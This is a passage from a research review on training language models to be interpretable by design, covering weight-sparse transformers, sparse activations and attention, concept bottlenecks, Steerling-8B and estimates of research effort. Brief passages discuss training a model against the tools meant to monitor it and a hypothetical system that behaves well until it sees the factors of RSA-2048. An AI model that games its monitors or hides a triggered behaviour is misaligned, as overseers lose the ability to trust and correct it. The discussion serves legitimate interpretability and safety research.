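| Sparse, from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

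*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 workshop abstract, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the easier test. Every figure is lower on the stricter test, but the advantage of sparse models is larger. This evidence does not involve pruned circuits, so it separately supports the claim that sparse training makes networks easier to interpret.

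Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model lack a reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of its weights are interpretable if we include the zeros, but this is true of any network that is 99% zeros. The remaining 1% are the weights people need to understand. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strict test.

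The rules also show only when a weight matters, not what it does. They describe a token and its close neighbours, so they cannot capture a weight that depends on the meaning of a sentence. Some unexplained weights may therefore have a simple role that this method cannot express. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the ranking of the four models stays the same.

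### Cheaper forms of sparsity

Other researchers have looked for ways to achieve sparsity with fewer drawbacks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) returned to sparse activations but set a hard limit on how many neurons can be active. Their main model, trained on children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 neurons each. At every token, only the eight most active neurons in each layer keep their activations, and the rest are set to zero. Unlike softmax linear units, this method leaves no weak activations for a later normalisation to enlarge.

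They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons, then use only the description to predict which new pieces of text would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. That dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse one needed eight times as many. Across 35 models, the loss followed roughly

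L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where K is the number of active neurons and M is a layer's width, measured in multiples of 256 neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. This is far cheaper than a hundredfold, although the computer still has to calculate all 8,192 sums in a layer to find the eight largest, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models.

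Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" almost as confidently as the full model. The median circuit in 15 further examples had 12 neurons. But they found these circuits by setting all the other neurons to zero, a method open to the same doubts as the replication's pruning. Their test of a single neuron is more convincing. When they set a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

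Sparse attention has reached larger models. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with ordinary trained models and trained them further to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible while keeping the loss close to a target. The quantity they minimise is

(expected number of connections) + λ × (loss − target)

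Here λ multiplies the loss, and the program adjusts it during training. If the loss is above the target, λ rises and training prioritizes performance. If the loss is below the target, λ falls and training removes more connections.

The largest model tried was OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Its loss was originally 2.25, and the target was 2.29. The finished model's loss was within 0.01 of the target, and it used only 0.44% of its attention connections. It also kept most of its performance on standard tests. In the sparse models, circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and had up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

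This method comes closer to satisfying the intermediate claim on size and cost than weight-sparse training does, but it makes only part of the model sparse. It is easier to trace which tokens information comes from, but the neurons that process that information remain as dense as before. To interpret those neurons, Draye and colleagues used a post-hoc method in which they trained a separate network to approximate what the neurons do.

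## Methods tried: training on named concepts

Researchers who train on named concepts decide before training what parts of the network will represent. They label the training data with categories that people already understand, then train the network to give its predictions in those categories. Researchers who use penalties or sparsity have to work out what each part represents after training.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

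In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts in two steps. One part of the network turns an input x into a list c of scores for human-named concepts, and another part predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

A bird classifier might score "red wings" and "hooked beak" before naming the species. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the answer, so the data need labels for both. If the final step is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, correct a mistaken score and watch the answer change.

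However, small differences between scores can carry information about things other than the named concepts, which is called *leakage*. Suppose a network gives sports stories about men a "sports" score of 0.91 and sports stories about women a score of 0.89. A later layer that computes 100 × score − 90 gets 1 for the men and −1 for the women, so the answer can depend on gender. A person reading the scores sees about 0.9 for "sports" both times. Compared with giving every sports story a score of 0.90, this raises the average concept loss by less than 0.0001. The concept loss therefore does little to prevent leakage if the extra information improves the answers.

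Koh's group dealt with this by training the final step on the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores, so it never learned to use small differences in those scores. But the final step can use only what the labels contain, and no list of labels covers everything in a text or picture. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues added a channel of unlabelled concepts to bottleneck models that generate data. The new channel can carry the information the labels leave out, but people have to interpret it.

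### How Steerling-8B works

Ismail's company, Guide Labs, has since applied these ideas to a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company announced the model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in blanks instead of always predicting the next token. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens that all start out blank. One reason for this design is that the model learns to handle blanks, so a program can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank.

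For each position in the text, the network produces a list h of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, the last layer uses h to give every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 *known* concepts, which have names and training labels. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which the model forms by itself. The *residual* ε is whatever remains. Because the last layer is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

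score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the last layer's list of weights for that token. Suppose "Mediterranean cuisine" is active at 0.8, and the product of its vector with the weights for "olive" is 2.5. The concept then adds exactly 2 to the score of "olive". In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one prediction.

The concept vectors in this design must overlap, because there are about 135,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless say that the design avoids superposition, because every concept has its own vector. Its advantage over an ordinary network is that people know where the vectors are.

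Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_language + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ L_independence

The language loss measures how well the model fills in hidden tokens. The concept loss compares its concept scores with the labels. Each label covers a *chunk* of text, typically about 150 tokens, without saying which tokens express the concept. The program therefore calculates the chance that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens:

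P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_T)

where k_t is the concept's activation at token t. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.78. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the labelled ones leave out of h, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts.

To prevent leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concept scores with the true labels, as Koh's group had done. They did this every time at the start of training and half the time by the end of the main run, then reduced it to zero over the last 150 billion tokens, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use. They say leakage arises when the language loss acts on predicted scores, so it could occur in this last stage. The concept loss still discouraged leakage, but none of their four measures of interpretability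 tests for it directly.

### Where the labels come from

No person could label a trillion tokens, so Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million chunks from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, such as one containing "missing pet" and "missing dog". The language model rated the clusters for coherence and named the ones that passed. The researchers merged near-duplicates and added short lists of labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment.

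A smaller model with about 0.6 billion parameters then learned to assign the labels and annotated the whole training corpus. At two operations per parameter per token, labelling 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 2% of the computing used to train Steerling-8B. Labelling therefore accounts for only a small part of the extra computing needed for interpretability.

The labels are noisy. A language model rated how well they fit the text from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 on new text. People who rated a small sample of tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher than the language model.

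Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts. They showed nine annotators the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. In 55% of responses the annotators found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where they came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that Atlas names its clusters well, at least for the concepts tested.

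### How much of the output passes through concepts

For each token, Madsen and colleagues calculated the share of the score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

This averaged 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 afterwards. The February announcement gives a figure of over 84%. All three figures combine known and unknown concepts, so they do not show how much of the output passes through concepts that had a name before training.

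Guide Labs names the unknown concepts after training. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that the company looks at which tokens each concept's vector favours most and labels any theme it finds, such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages or typing errors. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, the unknown concepts mostly score around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones, though a language model judged the two groups about equally clear. Naming concepts after training is post-hoc interpretability, even if the model's design makes it easier, and three quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts need it.

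A high contribution also doesn't mean that the concepts explain the model's choice. Suppose the model is choosing between 408, the right answer, and 407 to complete "17 × 24 =". Known concepts such as "arithmetic" add 6 to both scores. Unknown concepts add 2 to the score of 408 and 1 to the score of 407, while the residual adds 0.5 and 0. The totals are 8.5 and 7, so the model writes 408, and by the formula 94% of its score comes from concepts. But the known concepts add the same amount to both scores, so they don't explain why the model chose 408 over 407.

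The fact that the contributions add up exactly is not evidence of interpretability either. Since ε is defined as whatever is left over, the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are, so with ε included the finished model gives the same output as it would without the split. Anyone could divide an ordinary model's h into arbitrary vectors and a remainder, and the contributions would add up just as exactly. A real test is whether the model still works without ε.

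Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the concepts provide most of the information the last layer needs. Training had prepared the model for this removal by randomly dropping parts of the residual. Madsen and colleagues also compared smaller models, with about a billion parameters, and found that a strict bottleneck, with no residual at all, reduced capability enough that they kept the residual.

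### Whether interpretability improves with scale

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues claim that models become easier to understand as they grow. They base this on four measures: concept loss and independence loss, for which lower is better, and concept contribution and alignment, for which higher is better. For alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a known concept's vector favours match the concept's name.

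| Measure | Steerling-8B after the main training run | After 150 billion more tokens | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that Steerling-8B detects concepts, because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk when Madsen and colleagues tested it. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The AUC of 96.2% in the February announcement is better evidence, since a model that ignored the text would score 50%.

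All four measures improved as computing power increased, both for diffusion models and for models that generate one token at a time. Madsen and colleagues describe the range of computing power as three orders of magnitude, but that depends on including Steerling-8B. The smaller models trained with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a 31-fold range, and Steerling-8B is a single data point at about 250 times the top of that range.

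Steerling-8B's results were close to the trend on some measures but not all. Before instruction tuning, its contribution and alignment were slightly below the 0.915 and 3.87 predicted from computing power alone. Its independence loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted the same way. But that loss was much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that treated model size and training data separately and fitted the smaller models better.

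More training did not always help. In the main run, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, and the independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in the loss to hiding too many tokens and relying more on predicted concepts, and say neither problem was visible in small trials. Instruction tuning later increased the overlap between the known and unknown parts. Scaling improved these measures under the conditions tested, but changes to the training recipe could undo some of the gains.

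The four measures test only whether the model detects topics and uses them in its last step. A larger model could therefore improve steadily on all of them while the computation that chooses those topics becomes harder to follow.

### Performance and cost

In a summary also titled *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six models of similar size before instruction tuning. The averages cover seven tests, including MMLU, which tests knowledge with exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

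| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

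Steerling-8B's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six models, close to the company's claim of roughly 10%. It beats two of the three models trained with about twice as much computation, but scores ten points below LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table. After instruction tuning, it averages 33.6 on a different set of six tests, 26% below the 45.4 average of the five models compared with it. None of these models is close to the most capable models of 2026, so the comparison is evidence about the intermediate claim but not the strong one.

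Other mistakes and choices affected the scores. Madsen and colleagues found that hiding too many tokens had damaged the model's knowledge, and that the main training data contained too little mathematics and code. Correcting this over the last 150 billion tokens raised the GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4. The benchmark gap therefore does not show how much interpretability lowers performance.

The smaller models give a better estimate because the researchers trained them both with and without concepts. Guide Labs says the models with concepts had a slightly higher loss and that the gap did not grow with training compute. In the fitted curves, loss falls faster for the models with concepts. For diffusion models, it falls roughly as C^(−0.072) with concepts and C^(−0.053) without, where C is training compute.

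Madsen and colleagues warn that part of this difference comes from the fixed size of the concept list. The parts of the network that handle concepts make up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so the smallest models look unusually bad. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models. The comparison at this size is with other organisations' models, so no one has directly measured how much extra compute concepts require in an 8-billion-parameter model. Still, the evidence suggests it is far less than the hundredfold increase that weight-sparse training can require.

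### Training on the explanation

A research forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B* (2026), objects that Guide Labs trained the model on the same concept activations people use to inspect it. The concept loss rewards activations that match the labels, so the model might look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions". The post calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name some alignment researchers use for training an AI system against the tools meant to monitor it.

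The design partly answers this objection. In the last layer, removing one concept's contribution and leaving the rest unchanged shifts each token's score by exactly the stated amount. Removing the residual has only a small effect, which also suggests that the model doesn't rely mainly on information outside the concepts. But the earlier layers might already determine the answer, and the concept scores might then only describe it.

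Madsen and colleagues ran a causal test by *steering* the model, which meant adding a concept's vector to h in the network's later layers and checking whether the generated text was about that concept. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model scored the texts from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence and, separately, on quality. After the main training run, steering scored higher than describing the concept in the prompt on presence (1.07 versus 0.91) but lower on quality (0.97 versus 1.59).

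For roughly a third of the concepts, the model's score for the concept stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added the concept's vector. The model had a vector for expressing the concept and a separate, unconnected detector for recognising it. A user who saw such a concept in an explanation could not assume that it worked as a control.

The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering. One new loss rewarded a high concept score wherever they added the vector, and another rewarded words typical of the concept. In the final model, presence rose to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. A comparison with and without this training confirmed that it helped, with little effect on other benchmarks. The training makes steering more useful but weaker as a reply to the objection, because the model has now been trained on what the test measures. The test also shows only that adding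 a concept can produce text about it, not that the concepts listed for an ordinary answer were the reason for that answer.

Subtracting a concept helps test whether its name fully describes what its vector does. For example, subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" from the token scores made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The concept's vector had been making those words less likely, an effect that would be hard to guess from its name. The researchers then cancelled only the vector's positive effects, which makes suppression work better but leaves the name an incomplete description of what the vector does.

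### A readable last layer

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular explanations and say they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The concept layer's input, h, comes from a transformer that contains about 96% of the model's parameters, and nothing in the training makes the circuits that produce h readable. Classic concept bottlenecks have the same limit, since people can follow the step from concepts to answer but not how the network found the concepts.

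In Filan's example, a system behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. A concept layer could reveal a suspicious concept if one were active, but it wouldn't show how the system would respond to those factors, which nobody can yet supply.

Steerling-8B is therefore a counterexample to the statement that there is no known way to train a useful language model with built-in explanations of its outputs. Sceptics of the intermediate claim could still be right if understanding means mechanistic understanding, because nobody has shown that people can use the model's concepts to work out its algorithms. The measurements described here come from Guide Labs itself, but the company has released the base model's weights, so outside researchers can check for leakage and test whether removing a concept has the effects its name suggests.

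## How much of the space of possible methods has been tried

A failed search for a method is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search covered the possible methods. Nobody can list them all, because any quantity that a computer can calculate from a network could serve as a penalty. But we can sort the published methods by the choices that define them and see which combinations are missing.

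### A grid of published methods

Two surveys provide most of the entries. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts designs into five families by how they build interpretability into the architecture, the training objective or the path of computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of sparsity and two new building blocks for networks.

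The table sorts methods by what they make simple and how they do it. Brackets give the largest test, in parameters where the number is known. "Optimiser" includes the starting weights and the rule for changing them. Some methods divide a layer into small groups of neurons, called *experts*, and run only a few experts for each token. "None" means neither survey describes a method of that kind.

| Made simple | Penalty | Hard constraint | Architecture | Optimiser | Data | Later fine-tuning |
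|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fewer nonzero weights (small code models) | Weight-sparse transformers (tens of millions of nonzero weights) | Layers with simpler algebra (small models) | None | None | Pruning a trained network (image transformer) |
| Activations | Fewer attention links (model of interacting objects) | Eight active neurons per layer (22 million) | Softmax linear units (50 billion) | None | None | Sparse attention (7 billion) |
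| Modules | Short connections, separate clusters (toy networks) | Experts with separate outputs (274 million) | Very many small experts (small or moderate) | Grouped starting weights (400,000) | Experts tied to a task or language (translation models) | None |
| Concepts | Keeping concepts out of unlabelled parts (language models) | Strict concept bottleneck (1 billion) | Fixed meanings for each word (small language models) | None | Steerling-8B (8 billion) | Steerling-8B's training for steering (8 billion) |
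| Description length | Tree regularisation (55,000) | Circuits limited to a simple programming language (small tasks) | Curves that convert to formulas (small networks) | None | None | None |

Some methods belong in several cells. Steerling-8B, for example, needs labelled data, extra losses and a special layer.

The optimiser column has only one entry, but its result was encouraging. Filan and colleagues changed only the starting weights and got a more divided network with almost no loss of accuracy. If basins of understandable networks exist but are narrow, changing where training starts may matter more than adding a penalty to the loss.

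The data column has entries only for methods in which people supplied labels. Researchers have trained readable models on children's stories and simple code, but they chose that data mainly to keep the experiments manageable. No method in either survey rewrites the training data to give the network something more orderly to learn.

Half of the description-length row is also empty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda by Lee Sharkey and others, warns that sparsity stops being a good stand-in for interpretability when training optimises for it strongly enough. It suggests that minimum description length, which favours whatever takes the fewest bits to write down, might be a better target. The suggestion concerns post-hoc tools, but it applies equally to regularisers.

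### Why a "fraction searched" is ill-defined

The share of filled cells in the table is a poor measure of how much of the space researchers have searched, because it depends on what we count. 21 of the 30 cells are filled, or 70%. The figure rises to 80% if we drop the optimiser column, and falls to 17% if we count only the cells that record a test with about a billion parameters or more. Methods can also combine cells, and 30 cells have more than a billion possible combinations.

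One entry doesn't exhaust a cell, either. In the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) follows the same training convention but extracts its main circuits from models where 250 in 1,000 are. The two experiments share a cell but might have quite different results.

The detection probability depends on how likely each cell is to contain a method, and we can't learn that by counting cells. For example, someone who thinks the answer lies in the optimiser will say that the search has hardly begun. It is more useful to ask how different the ideas were, whether they failed for the same reason, and whether each was tested fairly.

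### Failures with a common cause

The 21 filled cells contain far fewer than 21 independent ideas. Much of the work on weights and activations assumes that a network is easier to understand when few of them are nonzero. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this by pruning a vision transformer, an image model, after training. The weights became more modular, but the computation did not become simpler. The circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did. This is a reason to doubt sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, though a weaker one for networks trained to be sparse from the start, whose individual weights did turn out to be easier to interpret.

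Other methods failed because they constrained only one part of the network, and training used a part that was left unconstrained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that many attempts to make activations interpretable performed poorly and also let superposition "sneak through". With softmax linear units, superposition returned through the normalisation step. In concept bottlenecks, unwanted information leaks through small differences in the concept scores.

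Barez and colleagues take the softmax result as a reason to constrain the whole network instead. I would therefore count these failures as little more than one failure. They are good evidence against local constraints but little evidence about global ones. Weight sparsity is the main global constraint in the table, and its main problem so far is the amount of compute it needs.

### Whether each attempt had a fair trial

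Researchers tested softmax linear units in models with up to 50 billion parameters. That is large enough to treat their failure to make models understandable as evidence against the method. Gao, Meng and colleagues note that researchers have tested most interpretable-by-design architectures only at small or moderate scale. They add that the field has no widely accepted measure of interpretability, so researchers could also fail to recognise a method that works.

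The methods tried so far may also be poorly tuned. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI doubt that their training explores the possible patterns of nonzero weights efficiently. They also suspect that their models are too narrow, with thousands of units per layer compared with the millions that post-hoc tools use. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their 35 models only once, all from the same random seed. In the widest and sparsest of them, 22.9% of the neurons were almost never active. Better training might fix such faults, so these results give only a loose upper limit on how much is lost by training for interpretability.

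### Combinations still on the list

Gao and colleagues suggest weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models as a next step. They found that sparse weights let them keep more activations nonzero before neurons took on several meanings. They expect a mixture of experts to have a similar effect on weights. If each token uses only some of the weights, a model might have more of them without using superposition.

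Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Mixture of Wide Experts*. Each layer has 768 experts, of which 38 run for each token. Each expert reads the layer's whole input but writes to a single output of its own, whereas in an ordinary mixture of experts, every active expert adds to all 768 outputs. Two experts therefore cannot overwrite each other within a layer, though later layers can still mix their outputs.

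To measure readability, a language model described each output using some passages and tested the description on other passages. The score was higher if the description fitted that output better than it fitted other outputs.

| Model | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, with nearly equal compute | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Experts with separate outputs | 2.417 | 0.523 |

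The readable model beats the dense one on both measures, but it stores 274 million parameters, compared with the dense model's 104 million, so a standard mixture of experts is the fairer comparison. The readable model's loss is about 9% higher than the standard mixture's. If loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), the rate Filan used in 2020, closing that gap would take roughly 5.5 times the compute. This estimate is rough, but it is well below a hundredfold.

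The researchers recorded seven outputs that were active on "A right angle is 90" and added their values while the model processed the prompt "A rectangle has four". This changed the model's next word from "sides" to "degrees", which shows that the outputs affect behaviour, but not that people understand the algorithms behind them. The weights inside each expert are also dense, so the combination that OpenAI's researchers proposed is still untested.

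*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes other proposals, such as limiting how many attention heads can link the same two tokens. It also suggests that a better theory of how to divide trained networks into parts could show how to train networks that are already divided. If so, people may not find some methods until that theory exists, however many penalties they try.

### Scores against the three claims

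| Method | Modest claim | Intermediate claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree regularisation | Partial: explains decisions, not internals | Untested | Untested |
| Clusterability | Unclear: nobody tested understanding | Untested | Untested |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Met on some toy tasks | Untested | Untested |
| Softmax linear units | Partial: more readable neurons | Passes on cost, fails on understanding | Passes on cost, fails on understanding |
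| Weight-sparse transformers | Partial: a few circuits explained | Fails on cost | Fails on cost |
| Eight active neurons per layer | Partial: readable neurons | Cost promising, larger models untested | Untested |
| Experts with separate outputs | Partial: readable outputs | Cost promising, larger models untested | Untested |
| Sparse attention | Partial: readable attention | Passes on size and cost, but neurons stay dense | Untested |
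| Steerling-8B | Partial: readable last layer | Passes on size and probably cost, fails on mechanism | Untested |

No method passes every test for the intermediate claim, and most of the column for the strong claim is blank. For the most capable systems, the lack of a known method mostly reflects how little has been tried.

### Unpublished failures

Researchers may have searched more of the space than the literature shows, because failed attempts are seldom published. If one in five were published, ten published failures would suggest about forty unpublished ones. Those forty would change little if they repeated familiar ideas, but if they were spread over the parts of the space with no published attempts, the search would be much more thorough than it looks, and a method correspondingly less likely to exist.

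No count of failed methods is available, but some appear as side results in papers about something else, where a reader looking for them would easily miss them. Gao and colleagues mention that a penalty on nonzero weights did slightly worse than their hard limit, and Madsen and colleagues that a strict bottleneck reduced capability.

Unseen failures are probably most common among experiments that take little time and compute. A student can try a new penalty on a small network in an afternoon and forget about it, while few groups have the resources to train an 8-billion-parameter model and then abandon it. Unseen failures should therefore raise the detection probability more for small networks than for large ones.

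### What near misses show

A plain failure shows only that an attempt did not work. A near miss also shows by how much it fell short, and tests at several sizes show whether the gap is closing. Suppose that, for training compute C, an ordinary network and an understandable one have losses

L_ordinary = a C^(−α) and L_understandable = b C^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the understandable network needs (b/a)^(1/α) times as much compute to match the ordinary one at every size. With α at 0.05, a loss 3% higher means 1.8 times the compute, and a loss 26% higher means about 100 times. This fixed multiple gives the strong claim no more support at larger scales, though a small multiple is compatible with the intermediate claim. If β is larger than α, the multiple shrinks as networks grow, which would favour the strong claim.

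Sparse activations seem to raise the loss only slightly, and by the same proportion at every width. In the formula of Korznikov and colleagues, width and the number of active neurons contribute separate factors to the loss, so going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises it by about 3% at any width. This result comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories, and the inactive neurons in the widest models suggest that extra width may stop helping.

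In the fitted curves, the penalty for concept training appears to shrink with scale, both in diffusion models and in models that generate one token at a time, where the exponent is 0.070 with concepts and 0.060 without. But the fixed list of concepts exaggerates this trend, and Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a "small, fixed" offset. The curves are also unreliable far beyond the sizes tested. Adding concepts lowers the estimated loss with unlimited parameters and data from 1.857 to 1.193, and concept labels cannot make text that much more predictable.

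One part of the overhead of using concepts, the concept layer's share of the parameters, shrinks as networks get larger. The layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width times the number of layers, so Madsen and colleagues expect the layer's share to drop below 1% in the largest models.

Weight sparsity requires the most compute and gives the deepest understanding. The gains from making sparse models larger are encouraging, but Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, without showing how that ratio changes with model size.

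In the current data, the penalty for interpretability is therefore roughly fixed, with no clear case of it falling. It is low when a method makes only neurons or the last layer readable, and high when the method exposes algorithms. This favours the intermediate claim if partial understanding is enough, and counts against the strong claim if understanding has to be mechanistic. The evidence against the strong claim would weaken considerably if someone trained weight-sparse and dense models at several sizes and found that the multiple shrinks as size increases.

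## How many people and how much computing have gone into the search

How much a failed search shows depends on how hard people searched and what they tried. The available counts of researchers and papers cover all of AI safety or all of interpretability, so estimating the numbers for interpretability by design means narrowing these counts down, with some guesswork at each step.

### People

*Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and six times as many by 2025. A list of organisations from September 2025 has 68 active groups in technical AI safety research, with about 620 full-time staff. Ten of these groups specialise in interpretability. They have 122 staff, about a fifth of the total, and all date from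 2021 or later.

The figure of 122 is very rough. The list puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI are counted under other categories. A researcher at one university centre said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a newspaper column from March 2026, reports a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 119 at Anthropic alone, almost three times the list's 40, though the 119 include safety staff of every kind. The first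 three companies all said Glass.ai's estimates were too low.

Far fewer people train networks to be understandable. OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers has six authors. Madsen and eight colleagues built Steerling-8B, although the 2025 list shows only four staff at Guide Labs. If these two teams were the whole field, it would have 15 people. A high estimate is about 90, which assumes that there are three times as many interpretability researchers as the list shows and that a quarter of them do this work.

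To get from current staff to total effort, we need a growth rate. The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If design work grew at the same rate and now takes E person-years a year, the total so far is

E × (1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.21² + …) ≈ 5.8 E

or roughly 90 to 500 person-years. The 11,000 employees of those four companies put in that much work in somewhere between three days and two and a half weeks. This leaves out most academics who work on simple models or disentanglement, and some of them have searched hard. Locatello's group trained more than 12,000 models in its study of disentanglement. Given its own impossibility theorem, though, those runs were much less informative than 12,000 independent attempts.

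A small team can be enough to solve a hard problem. According to Mint, DeepMind had about 4,000 employees, but a core group of roughly a dozen did most of its work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. That group could train its system on protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting, and check its predictions against measured structures. People who train networks to be understandable have no comparable collection of right answers.

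### Papers

The three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted them by title and abstract. It put 2,328 under AI safety and 657 of those under interpretability, which is 1.2% of all the papers. Madsen and colleagues write that a "tremendous amount of scholarship" has gone into explaining models after training. If one in ten of the interpretability papers is about interpretability by design, which is a guess, there have been about 66 such papers, or one in every 850 accepted.

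The sorting could miss design papers, because it put explainable AI in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability. It also excluded workshop papers and preprints, where much safety research appears. Counts of organisations seem to miss many researchers too, since only 16% of the 2026 safety papers with available text had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of the other authors presumably work on safety only part of the time, but the low share is still a reason to favour the upper half of the range of 90 to 500 person-years.

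The search has grown a lot since Filan called it slight in 2020. The total staff time devoted to it grew 21% a year, or 2.6-fold in the five years to 2025. The cumulative number of safety papers at the three conferences rose 67-fold, from 35 at the end of 2020 to 2,328, although that count starts only in 2019. In Cotton-Barratt's model, every tenfold increase in total effort is equally likely to bring the solution. Since 2020, total effort has grown by 0.4 powers of ten if measured by staff time, or 1.8 if measured by papers.

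### Money

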